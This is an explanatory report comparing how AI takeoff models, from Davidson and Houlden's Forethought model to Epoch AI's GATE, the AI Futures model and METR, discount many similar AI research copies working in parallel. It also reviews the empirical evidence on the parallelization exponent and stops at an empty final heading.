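# How AI takeoff models value many similar AI researchers working in parallel

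## What do takeoff models count when they count AI researchers?

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do much or all of the research that improves them. Most such models are adapted from growth economics, where economists have long related the pace of technological progress to the number of people doing research. Forecasters replace the people with copies, which are running instances of one trained AI model, and ask how progress changes when a company can start thousands or millions of them. Much of the debate is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps speeding up through better software alone while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

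### A workforce that enlarges itself

In this literature, software means everything about an AI system except the chips: training methods, network designs, data, and the tools built around the model. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of the AI. Those copies do research that improves the software further, so the chips can run even more copies. This loop doesn't necessarily accelerate, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

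Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the non-profit research group Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, they take three months and four and a half months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and every later one takes 75% as long as the one before. Software would then become infinitely efficient after eight months, though Eth and Davidson note that physical limits would intervene. Progress speeds up only if each doubling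 takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

In reality, the starting number would be far above one. Training a frontier model takes much more computing power than running a copy of it, so once a company finishes a training run, it can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Eth and Davidson estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the frontier systems of early 2025, with each copy producing about ten words a second, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

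*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's models generate about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, then divides that by one person's daily output. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, the result is 80 million digital workers. If a person's output is instead based on how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 used on programming tasks that take humans a known amount of time, the result is between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's final estimate has a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do. By comparison, the frontier laboratories together employed on the order of 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

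Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) do a similar division in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and estimate that OpenAI's computing power alone could run roughly 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They make the big assumption that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems to match experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would shrink that handicap, and would do so quickly if automated research is speeding up AI progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvement would enlarge the workforce a hundredfold over months or years, while the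 population of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

Each of these figures is the available computing power divided by the amount needed to produce one worker's output. This gives a number of interchangeable units, which a takeoff model still has to convert into effective research labor, the amount of research work that the workforce counts for after all discounts.

### The standard equation

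The usual conversion runs through an equation that economists built for human researchers:

dA/dt = a × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

The rate at which software improves equals a constant *a*, which sets the units, times research effort *E* to the power λ, times the level of software *A* to the power 1 − β. Versions of this equation differ mostly in what goes into *E*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes only the number of researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines thinking work with the computing power available for research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds effort up from many separate research tasks, some of which only humans can do.

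The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how much output is lost when researchers work in parallel. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time repeat or obstruct each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. At λ = 1 there is no loss, and the lower λ is, the less an enlarged workforce adds. The table gives the resulting multiple of progress when only the workforce changes and effort consists of labor alone.

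| λ | Workforce × 2 | Workforce × 10 | Workforce × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 4.0 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 2.0 | 7.9 |

The discount looks mild for a single doubling but is very large over the range that matters for AI. Going from 10,000 people to 10 million copies is a thousandfold increase, yet at λ = 0.3 it makes progress only about eight times as fast. The exponent is also the same at every workforce size, so going from ten copies to twenty speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from ten million to twenty million. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that this might not hold, because a fast-growing AI workforce might do the easily divided work first and be left with tasks that are harder to share out.

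The single number λ represents at least two problems. Chan and colleagues write that additional researchers "might duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to parallelize high-value R&D". When two teams run the same experiment, one team's work is wasted. Coordination can prevent that, but it can't let a second team start a step sooner if the step depends on an earlier result. What else λ might cover is disputed.

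Idea difficulty, β, describes the subject matter, not the workforce. Tadepalli cites two easy early gains in AI that nobody can make a second time: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. In the equation, if effort stays constant, each doubling of the software level multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^(−β). The growth rate therefore halves with each doubling if β = 1, and falls by about 16% if β = 0.25.

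Research also needs computing power for experiments. The labor weight, α, is the share of software progress attributed to thinking work, with the rest attributed to experiment compute. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden define research effort as labor to the power α times experiment compute to the power 1 − α. If experiment compute stays fixed while the copies multiply, doubling labor raises progress by a factor of 2^(λα). Their central values are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, which give 1.23, the same as the bottom row of the table. The total penalty on extra copies can therefore be much larger than λ alone suggests. Here λ lowers the exponent from 1 to 0.6 because copies get in each other's way, and the fixed supply of experiment compute separately halves it to 0.3. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace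 of AI Progress?* (2025) similarly concludes from interviews with five AI researchers that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with 900 times as much thinking work.

The last parameter, returns to research or r, combines the other three. Under full automation the workforce depends on the software. Whitfill and Wu write the number of copies as the software level times the computing power set aside for running them, divided by a constant for the cost of one copy. Double A and the number of copies doubles. Putting that into the equation, with all hardware fixed, makes the percentage growth rate of software proportional to A^(λα − β). If λα is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates by itself. Hence the definition

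r = λα / β

and the condition r > 1. Chan and colleagues, who leave experiment compute out for simplicity, use λ/β, which is the same thing with α set to 1. There is a more intuitive reading as well: r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy example r is about 0.63 in the version that fizzles and 1.7 in the version that explodes.

That example has no penalty for parallel work, since two AI researchers write twice as many papers as one. With λ set to 0.6 in the explosive version, two researchers together write 1.52 papers a month, and the second doubling takes almost two months instead of one and a half. Each later doubling takes 99% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates. At λ = 0.3, each doubling takes 22% longer than the one before, and progress fizzles even though ideas are no harder to find.

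### More copies, faster copies, better copies

A company with better software can use the gain to run more copies of its AI researchers, run the same number of copies faster, or run copies that are better at research. It is far from obvious that a discount for parallel work should apply to all three.

A copy that thinks thirty times as fast does its work in sequence, so each step can build on the one before, whereas thirty copies working at once may all start down the same path. Davidson and Houlden account for this difference when they estimate how much progress would jump when AI first takes over the research. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labor by 900. The thirtyfold rise in numbers is reduced by both λ and the shortage of experiment compute, and multiplies progress by 2.8. The thirtyfold rise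 in speed is reduced only by the compute shortage, and multiplies progress by 5.5. Together they multiply progress by about 15. The same formula would give 7.7 if the whole 900-fold increase came from extra copies, and 30 if it all came from speed.

Quality is harder to put on the same scale. Davidson and Houlden convert it into a number of copies. If an improvement in capability speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of parallel copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. They describe the assumptions behind this exchange rate as speculative. Tadepalli objects to using any such rate for research in general. If research labor is a single quantity, then some number of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and I think most readers will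 too.

 

Tadepalli's own model splits research into tasks. It separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Adding more copies therefore can't make up for a task that none of them can do. Within a single task, however, the model still treats doing the work better and doing it with less computing power as the same thing.

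It also matters which human researchers the copies match in ability. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson guesses that only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A million copies of one of them would be a different workforce from a million copies of an average employee. The copies can also improve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* lists more intelligent copies, with better research taste (skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results), as a way for automation to speed up research without adding simulated researchers.

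### The question of likeness

Even if the copies are as good as the best people and the count is right, the equation leaves out how similar the copies are to one another. Ten thousand human researchers have had different teachers, read different papers and formed different hunches. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Different instructions and some randomness will send the copies in different directions, but they will duplicate more work if they tend towards the same ideas, and miss more of one another's errors if they tend towards the same mistakes.

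The λ in takeoff models is based on human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for instance, take a value that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed for human research and apply it to AI researchers. For past research, a wrong λ does little harm because it produces a roughly offsetting error in β. With λ at 1, the estimate of β for the economy as a whole is 3.1; with λ at three quarters, MacAskill and Moorhouse use 2.4, and the ratio of the two parameters hardly changes. But the errors offset each other only while the same kind of researcher does the work. β describes the problems, which do not get easier when copies replace people. If λ is lower for copies than it was for the people who produced the historical record, then r after automation is lower than the r that forecasters measured before it.

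This report uses "diversity discount" to mean that possible loss, the research labor that disappears because copies think more alike than the same number of human researchers would. It is not an established parameter, and none of the equations above contains it. Copies may also have advantages as colleagues. Epoch AI notes that they will presumably not be tempted to leave and found a competitor, and Davidson and Houlden suggest that they could share their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. A λ chosen for human researchers might therefore be too high or too low for a workforce of near-identical copies.

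## How do the main models discount researchers working in parallel?

The main takeoff models share most of their mathematics, but they apply the discount for parallel work to different things. One applies it to dollars, another applies it only to programming, and in a third the number of AI copies has no effect on progress. Comparing only the exponents would therefore be misleading, and it is more useful to make the same change in each model. A thirtyfold increase in research labor is a convenient choice because Davidson and Houlden work through a version of it.

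### One exponent for all research effort

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was a starting point for several later ones. Davidson split research on AI software and on chips into many tasks, and had AI take over more of them as training runs grew. The model combines labor and experiment compute into a research input, which the standard growth equation turns into better software. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that the model uses an exponent of 0.7 on this input, so 30 times the input yields 10.8 times the progress. An AI worker that thinks twice as fast counts the same as two workers, so the discount applies to speed too. Later modelers have mostly chosen lower exponents, which impose a larger discount.

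Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, has a much lower exponent, but it applies to money. With A again standing for the level of software, the equation is

(dA/dt)/A = θ × A^(−φ) × I^λ

The left side is the percentage growth rate of software. On the right, θ is a constant, φ does the job of idea difficulty, and *I* is the number of dollars that go into software research each year. The default λ is 0.14, which Epoch AI gets by multiplying two numbers. One is 0.4, an estimate of the parallelization exponent for people working on the chess program Stockfish. The other is 0.35, for how strongly labor responds to a bigger research budget. (The paper's list of software parameters prints 0.0625 as the default, but the derivation and the calibration both use 0.14.)

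On these numbers, doubling the budget raises the labor input by only 27%. Thirty times the budget multiplies progress by 1.6, whereas thirty times the labor would multiply it by 3.9. Much of the apparently extreme penalty for parallel work in the 0.14 figure therefore reflects labor growing much more slowly than the budget.

*GATE* includes AI copies, called digital workers, but they work in the economy at large. They raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Epoch AI justifies measuring research input in dollars by arguing that total investment becomes a better measure as AI takes over from people. It adds that anyone who expects human bottlenecks can lower λ, the exponent on dollars. The paper also lists "serial vs. parallel constraints" among the considerations it omits when it reduces AI progress to a single measure of computing power. The model can therefore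 represent a workforce that thinks faster, or one whose members think alike, only by adjusting λ, and that adjustment would also apply to the years of human research.

Eth and Davidson's growth curves in the first of the two Forethought papers leave out stepping on toes, as does their example of AI researchers writing papers, so thirty times the labor gives thirty times the progress. The omission matters less for their main aim, which is to find out whether progress would accelerate at all. That depends on whether r is above 1, and they can estimate r without knowing λ, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If human researchers got in each other's way during those years, software improved more slowly as a result, so the estimate of r is already lower.

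The discounts change how quickly progress accelerates. At r = 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's later median estimate, each doubling of software takes 11% less time than the one before if there is no discount for parallel work or scarce compute, and about 3% less with their discounts. A modeler who leaves out stepping on toes can therefore correctly predict that progress speeds up but greatly overestimate how fast.

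### Thirty times as many researchers, thirty times as fast

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought model has the fullest treatment of the difference between more copies and faster copies. Its main equations are the standard one, which raises research effort E to the power λ, and E = L^α × C^(1 − α), where L is thinking work and C is the fixed supply of experiment compute. Its central values include λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, and imply β = 0.25.

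The product λα, written p, is 0.3. The returns to research are r = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, and each doubling of software takes 2^(0.25 − 0.3), or about 97%, as long as the one before.

Before any of this feedback begins, progress jumps because AI has just replaced the human researchers. The 15-fold jump from replacing each person with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast comes about as follows:

1. The number of researchers rises by a factor of 30. Stepping on toes reduces this to 30^0.6, or 7.7.
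2. Thinking speed rises by a factor of 30, with no such reduction. Effective research labor is now 7.7 × 30 = 231 times what it was, down from a nominal 900.
3. Labor accounts for only half of research effort, so progress rises by 231^0.5, or about 15.

Applying the labor weight to each change separately gives the same result, as 30^0.3 × 30^0.5. (The published calculation shows the exponent for numbers as α raised to the power λ, but its result requires multiplying them.)

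Davidson and Houlden describe the starting estimate as using the same model as their simulation, but the two apply the discount differently. In the simulation's main equations, λ applies to all research input, including compute, while in the starting estimate it applies only to the number of copies. Putting the 900-fold increase directly into L in the main equations would multiply progress by 900^0.3, or 7.7, whether the increase came from more copies or faster ones. This is half the published figure. Doubling experiment compute raises progress by 23% in the main equations and by 41% in the starting estimate.

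The broad version has some merit because, when two copies run the same experiment, it counts the wasted chips as well as the wasted labor. A discount on labor alone leaves out the chips. But the starting estimate seems more sensible about thinking speed, since it is hard to see why a researcher who thinks faster would interfere with other researchers' work.

The mismatch affects the forecasts less than one might expect because the simulation doesn't start from 15. Davidson and Houlden also consider several other estimates. Five AI researchers gave answers that convert to about a tenfold speed-up in software when they were asked directly about the effect of such a workforce, and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up at random from between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already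 have made many of the easy improvements. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so the median speed-up shortens the doubling time to about eleven days. Changing λ in the simulation doesn't change this initial speed-up.

Once the simulation is running, faster thinking keeps most of its advantage over extra copies, even though the main equations don't appear to treat speed differently. The advantage comes from the exchange rate between better software and extra copies. In the starting estimate, doubling the number of copies multiplies progress by 2^0.3, while doubling their speed multiplies it by 2^0.5. Doubling the speed therefore counts as 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, doublings of software, as long as whoever estimates r counts the improvements in these units.

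Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently, with p between 0.15 and 0.6, so lowering only p to represent more similar copies also changes how hard the model assumes ideas are to find. Suppose that similarity lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.4. Then p falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and, if idea difficulty (β) stays at 0.25, r falls from 1.2 to 0.8, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. If a user lowers only p and leaves r at 1.2, β implicitly falls from 0.25 to 0.17, which means ideas become easier to find.

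Davidson and Houlden defend the independent draws. They argue that their best evidence is about r itself, so a higher guess for λα should come with a higher guess for β. This reasoning works for uncertainty about past research, but a user has to lower p and r together to represent a diversity discount that begins with automation.

### Discounts on coding and on human labor

The models described so far use a single quantity, research labor, for everything from fixing bugs to choosing a research program. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, separates coding from research taste. Coding determines how quickly a company can implement experiments, and research taste determines how good the experiments are. The model applies the discount for parallel work only to coding.

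The model divides coding into many separate tasks. Each task receives some human labor and, once AI can do it, some AI labor. The AI labor equals the computing power assigned to the task times an efficiency multiplier. The model then combines the labor on all the tasks into a total, in which a surplus on one task makes up for very little of a shortage on another. It raises that total to a power of about 0.5 to get what its developers call serial coding labor. Four times as many coders therefore provide about twice as much serial coding labor, and thirty times as many provide about 5.5 times as much.

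Serial coding labor then combines with experiment compute:

X = [w × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is experiment throughput, roughly the rate at which the company completes experiments. L is now coding labor alone, and w sets the relative weight of compute. Compute is also discounted, with an exponent of 0.65, so doubling the number of chips doesn't double throughput either. ρ describes how well labor and compute can substitute for each other. Its median estimate is −0.155, which means they substitute slightly less well than in Davidson and Houlden's equations. Research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste, and it enters the growth equation without another exponent.

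The developers estimate that at the start of 2026 AI tools were as useful as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. Taking the square root converts this to a serial gain of 34%. If labor and compute have equal weight, thirty times as much coding labor with the same chips would raise throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

The model discounts faster AIs in the same way as more AIs. Its efficiency multiplier converts computing power into an equivalent amount of human coding, so an AI that codes thirty times as fast counts the same as thirty AIs. The model then takes the square root of the total. Davidson and Houlden would treat faster AIs and more AIs quite differently. The model also uses the same exponent for human and AI coders, though one of its developers has agreed that the two should ideally have separate penalties. A separate penalty for AI coders could include a discount for their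 lack of diversity in coding. It would not cover copies that all favor the same research directions, because that similarity belongs under research taste.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, cuts the AI Futures Model down from 33 parameters to 8. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the model is by Thomas Kwa. Its equation is

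dA/dt = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is human labor only, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People leave those tasks to AI and work on the rest. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labor as before, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much.

Kwa's equation does not include the number of AI copies. Kwa initially includes how much AI labor each automated task receives, then drops it on the assumption that AI finishes its share so quickly that the remaining human work always sets the pace. It makes no difference whether AI does this by running much faster than people or by running in parallel. Some human work always remains because f, the fraction of work that is automated, never quite reaches 1 in this model.

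The exponent α combines the penalty for parallel work with the labor weight. METR's parameter ranges put it between about 0.1 and 0.35. Automating 97% of tasks concentrates human labor thirtyfold on the rest, which multiplies progress by between 1.4 and 3.3. These returns are low, but the discount applies to the human researchers, who are already varied. A million AI copies that think alike would do as well as a million varied ones, as long as both finished their tasks before the humans did. Similarity could matter only by lowering f, the share of tasks automated, for instance if a blind spot common to all the copies kept them from doing some task.

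### When chips run short

If a thousand times as many researchers share the same chips, each gets a thousandth of the experiment compute. How much this slows research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments, and the models differ on that at least as much as on λ. Davidson and Houlden multiply a power of labor by a power of compute, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas. This form implies that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of chips, which they flag as an important assumption.

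Whitfill and Wu use a more general form, of the same kind as the equation for experiment throughput above. At ρ = 0 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is below zero, labor and compute are bottlenecks for each other, so with compute fixed, progress has a ceiling no matter how much labor a company adds. At ρ = −1, the formula describes projects that spend half their time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking took no time, each project would still take half as long as before, so progress could at most double.

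The table shows how a thousandfold increase in labor affects progress when compute stays fixed, labor and compute have equal weight, and λ applies to labor before the two combine.

| How well thinking replaces compute | λ = 1 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 | 7.9 | 2.8 | none |
| ρ = −0.155 (AI Futures median) | 13 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 88 |
| ρ = −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2 |

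The choice of λ changes the result more than tenfold under Cobb-Douglas but hardly matters at ρ = −1. In that case, a company that already has a thousand times its original labor and doubles it again gains about 2% at λ = 0.3 and 0.05% at λ = 1. The extra copies add almost nothing even if they never duplicate each other's work, and making them more varied would not raise the ceiling set by the scarce chips. Faster copies hit the same ceiling because they also only speed up the thinking. Choosing better experiments for those chips could still help, but the equation's labor term leaves this out.

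It is very uncertain whether the real world is near the top or the bottom of that table. Whitfill and Wu fitted data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in two ways and got opposite answers. In their baseline, labor and compute are good substitutes. When they allow for the growing size of frontier models, the two become complements, with ρ below zero. The second result fits Davidson and Houlden's observation that the most important experiments need about as much compute as training a leading model, and since those models keep growing, more chips haven't allowed more of these experiments.

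Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought compute mattered less, estimating that a tenfold cut would slow their progress by 40%. Under a simple power law, this implies an exponent of about 0.22 on compute, less than half of what Davidson and Houlden assume. But the interviews were about a tenfold compute cut for human teams, which is very different from a thousandfold increase in AI labor on fixed chips. METR's ranges give compute more weight, at 65% to 88% of the combined exponent. In the AI Futures Model, the 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times.

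The bottleneck might also ease. In the other Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past, so software progress could let a fixed supply of chips run more experiments. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* adds that a company with vast amounts of labor could move into research that needs less compute. Its equations leave this out, which is one reason its developers expect a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts. Kwa, who uses Cobb-Douglas, argues that the exact functional form matters little because the ratio of effective labor to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the forecast period. That argument is reasonable for a model in which people still do part of the work and the supply of chips keeps growing, but it is weaker for a software intelligence explosion, where copies multiply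 on a fixed stock of hardware.

Feedback from outside software research can change the outcome too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which advances in one make research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research with only 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent it if AI takes over tasks fast enough. A harsher penalty on parallel copies would presumably still weaken the feedback from software, but the economy as a whole could meet the condition for explosive growth even if the software sector fails the r > 1 test on its own.

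For software research alone, the models compare as follows.

| Model | Exponent | The discount falls on | Treatment of speed | Separate term for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.7 | All research input | Same as extra workers | None |
| *GATE* | 0.14 | Dollars for research | Not in the model | None |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | 1 in the growth curves | Nothing, though r reflects past losses | Same as extra copies | None |
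| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden), starting estimate | 0.6 | Number of copies | Exempt | None |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden), main equations | 0.6 | All research input, including compute | Counts as an equivalent number of copies | None |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | About 0.5 | Coding labor, human and AI | Same as extra coders | None |
| METR | About 0.1 to 0.35, including the labor weight | Human labor on tasks AI can't do | AI is always fast enough | None |

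## What evidence lies behind the size of the penalty?

The exponent λ in these models ranges from about 0.1 to 1. At 0.1, a thousandfold increase in researchers would only double the pace of progress. Few of these values come from measuring λ itself, and the existing measurements disagree.

### How duplicated research entered growth economics

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort, so a country that doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialized economies contradict this. Later data also conflict with Romer's model. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the pace of technological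 progress stayed roughly the same.

Takeoff models now use the equation from Jones's modified version of Romer's model. Romer's version is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. When β is above 0, steady progress requires a steadily growing research workforce, so long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows.

Models put an exponent on research because ideas differ from ordinary goods. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two teams doing the same research produce little more than one. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, distinguish accidental from deliberate duplication. Two researchers may independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or rival firms may knowingly race to be first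 with a more powerful computer chip. Copies of an AI researcher that all work for one company have no reason to race each other for patents, so some of what economists call "stepping on toes" may not apply to them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Jones and Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5. But Jones and Williams measure research effort by the economic output devoted to it, not by the number of researchers. They also didn't need a precise λ, because they were asking whether a market economy does too much research or too little. They found that it typically does too little, with exceptions only when duplication is extremely strong and the interest rate is also very high.

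### Duplication or harder ideas?

If the number of researchers rises twentyfold and progress doesn't speed up, the researchers may have been duplicating each other's work, or the remaining ideas may have become harder to find. A long record of steady growth can't separate these explanations. In the standard equation, technology grows at a constant percentage rate only if the gain from more researchers exactly cancels the loss from harder ideas:

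λ × (growth rate of research effort) = β × (growth rate of technology)

The two growth rates therefore determine only the ratio λ/β, which is r when effort consists of labor alone. Any λ fits them equally well if β changes in proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1.25%. β must then be 0.75 × 4/1.25 = 2.4 if λ is 0.75, and 3.2 if λ is 1, which is close to the 3.1 estimated from the actual data.

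The table extends the example to lower exponents and adds what each would imply if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold.

| Assumed λ | β that fits the same history | Immediate speed-up from 100 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 2.5 |

A permanent hundredfold increase would eventually raise technology to about 4.2 times the level it would otherwise have reached, whichever row is right. The rows differ in how quickly it gets there. That difference is often unimportant to an economist studying decades of gradual growth, but it matters when the workforce jumps suddenly. There is little historical evidence on such jumps, since even the twentyfold rise in researchers took 90 years.

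Real data aren't perfectly steady, so in principle small departures from the trend could reveal λ. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested this on US data from Bloom and colleagues. They measured output as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain, and input as research spending divided by the wages of educated workers, a stand-in for the number of researchers. The two series have a correlation of 0.974. By a standard rule of thumb, a correlation that high reduces the useful sample for estimating the exponents separately to 1 − 0.974², or about 5%, of its nominal size. The 67 years of data are then equivalent to about three years for estimating an equation with three unknowns.

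The resulting estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, which is compatible with every exponent in the takeoff models. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 simulated datasets, six of the fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. They couldn't reject a λ of zero at the usual level of significance, and they concluded that anyone who thinks a growing research workforce drove US productivity must believe it for other reasons. If one assumes that λ is positive, the estimate of the ratio is much more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

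### Direct estimates of the exponent

Some economists have estimated the exponent anyway, often from data on several countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists some of these estimates, most of them between 0.1 and 0.5. The estimates depend heavily on the statistical model used, and in Porter and Stern's work on the OECD countries they ranged from 0.20 to 0.85. With thirty times as many researchers, the lowest value would double the pace of progress and the highest would multiply it by 18.

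*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), put the average estimate at about 0.2, a much harsher penalty than most takeoff modelers assume for labor. It also found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labor and lower in those that covered only rich countries.

I doubt that these low values should simply replace the modelers' higher ones. Several of the older estimates relate research to the number of patents, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter that number even if research doesn't change. Studies that measure research by spending also overstate how much researchers obstruct each other if they ignore that bigger budgets raise salaries.

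Counting people instead of dollars doesn't account for differences in ability. The most able people tend to go into research first, so the average researcher becomes less able as the profession grows. Ekerdt and Wu, whose work MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, argue that this accounts for about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so this part of the penalty wouldn't apply to them. Taken at face value, the correction would raise a λ of 0.75 to about 0.88. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't make this adjustment, and they note that their forecast is slower as a result.

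### What the software data measure

Software is a closer match for AI research than the whole US economy, and the open-source chess program Stockfish has unusually good records. Its developers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of its improvement and a daily count of completed tests. The amount of testing rose and fell without closely tracking the level of the software, so they could estimate the exponents separately. They found a λ of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, a β of 0.48, and an r of 0.83.

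This is the source of the 0.4 that *GATE* uses as an exponent for labor. However, Erdil and colleagues measured the number of tests as their input, not the number of people working on Stockfish. Twice as many tests could come from twice as many developers, from the same developers trying more ideas, or from more computers. In the takeoff models' terms, tests resemble experiment compute at least as much as they resemble thinking work. Developers may also run more tests when they have a promising idea, and Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for that. They consider their evidence weaker than they would like, even for the claim that more testing led to faster progress.

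For other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers on the subject. The table gives their central estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Field | Time for software to double in efficiency | r | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) |
| Reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) |
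| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 2.1 (0.4 to 11.3) |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) |

The central values of λ are all above 1, but they are weak evidence that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Erdil and colleagues had only a single average growth rate for each field, so they started from a broad guess about both exponents and used the data to narrow it. Before they used any data, the top of the 90% range for λ was about 160 times the bottom. The computer vision data reduced that ratio to about 20, while reducing the ratio for r from about 1,400 to 3. The growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of researchers is informative about r, but the separate value of λ still depends heavily on the starting guess.

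Even the value of r is very uncertain. The doubling time for SAT solvers comes from a remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the same research team gives more weight to Stockfish than to the other four fields because its data are the best. But the simple method fails most clearly for Stockfish. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value from the full statistical model. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, later estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models also fall on both sides of 1, with very large uncertainty.

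Davidson and Houlden of Forethought nonetheless start from the computer vision figure of 1.4 to reach the r of 1.2 in their model. They double it because better training also makes AI more capable, then raise the result to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute will stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer get larger hardware to design for, and finally to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen as software advances. Each step is reasonable enough, but the last four depend heavily on judgment, and none of the five helps to determine λ.

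### Exponents chosen by judgment

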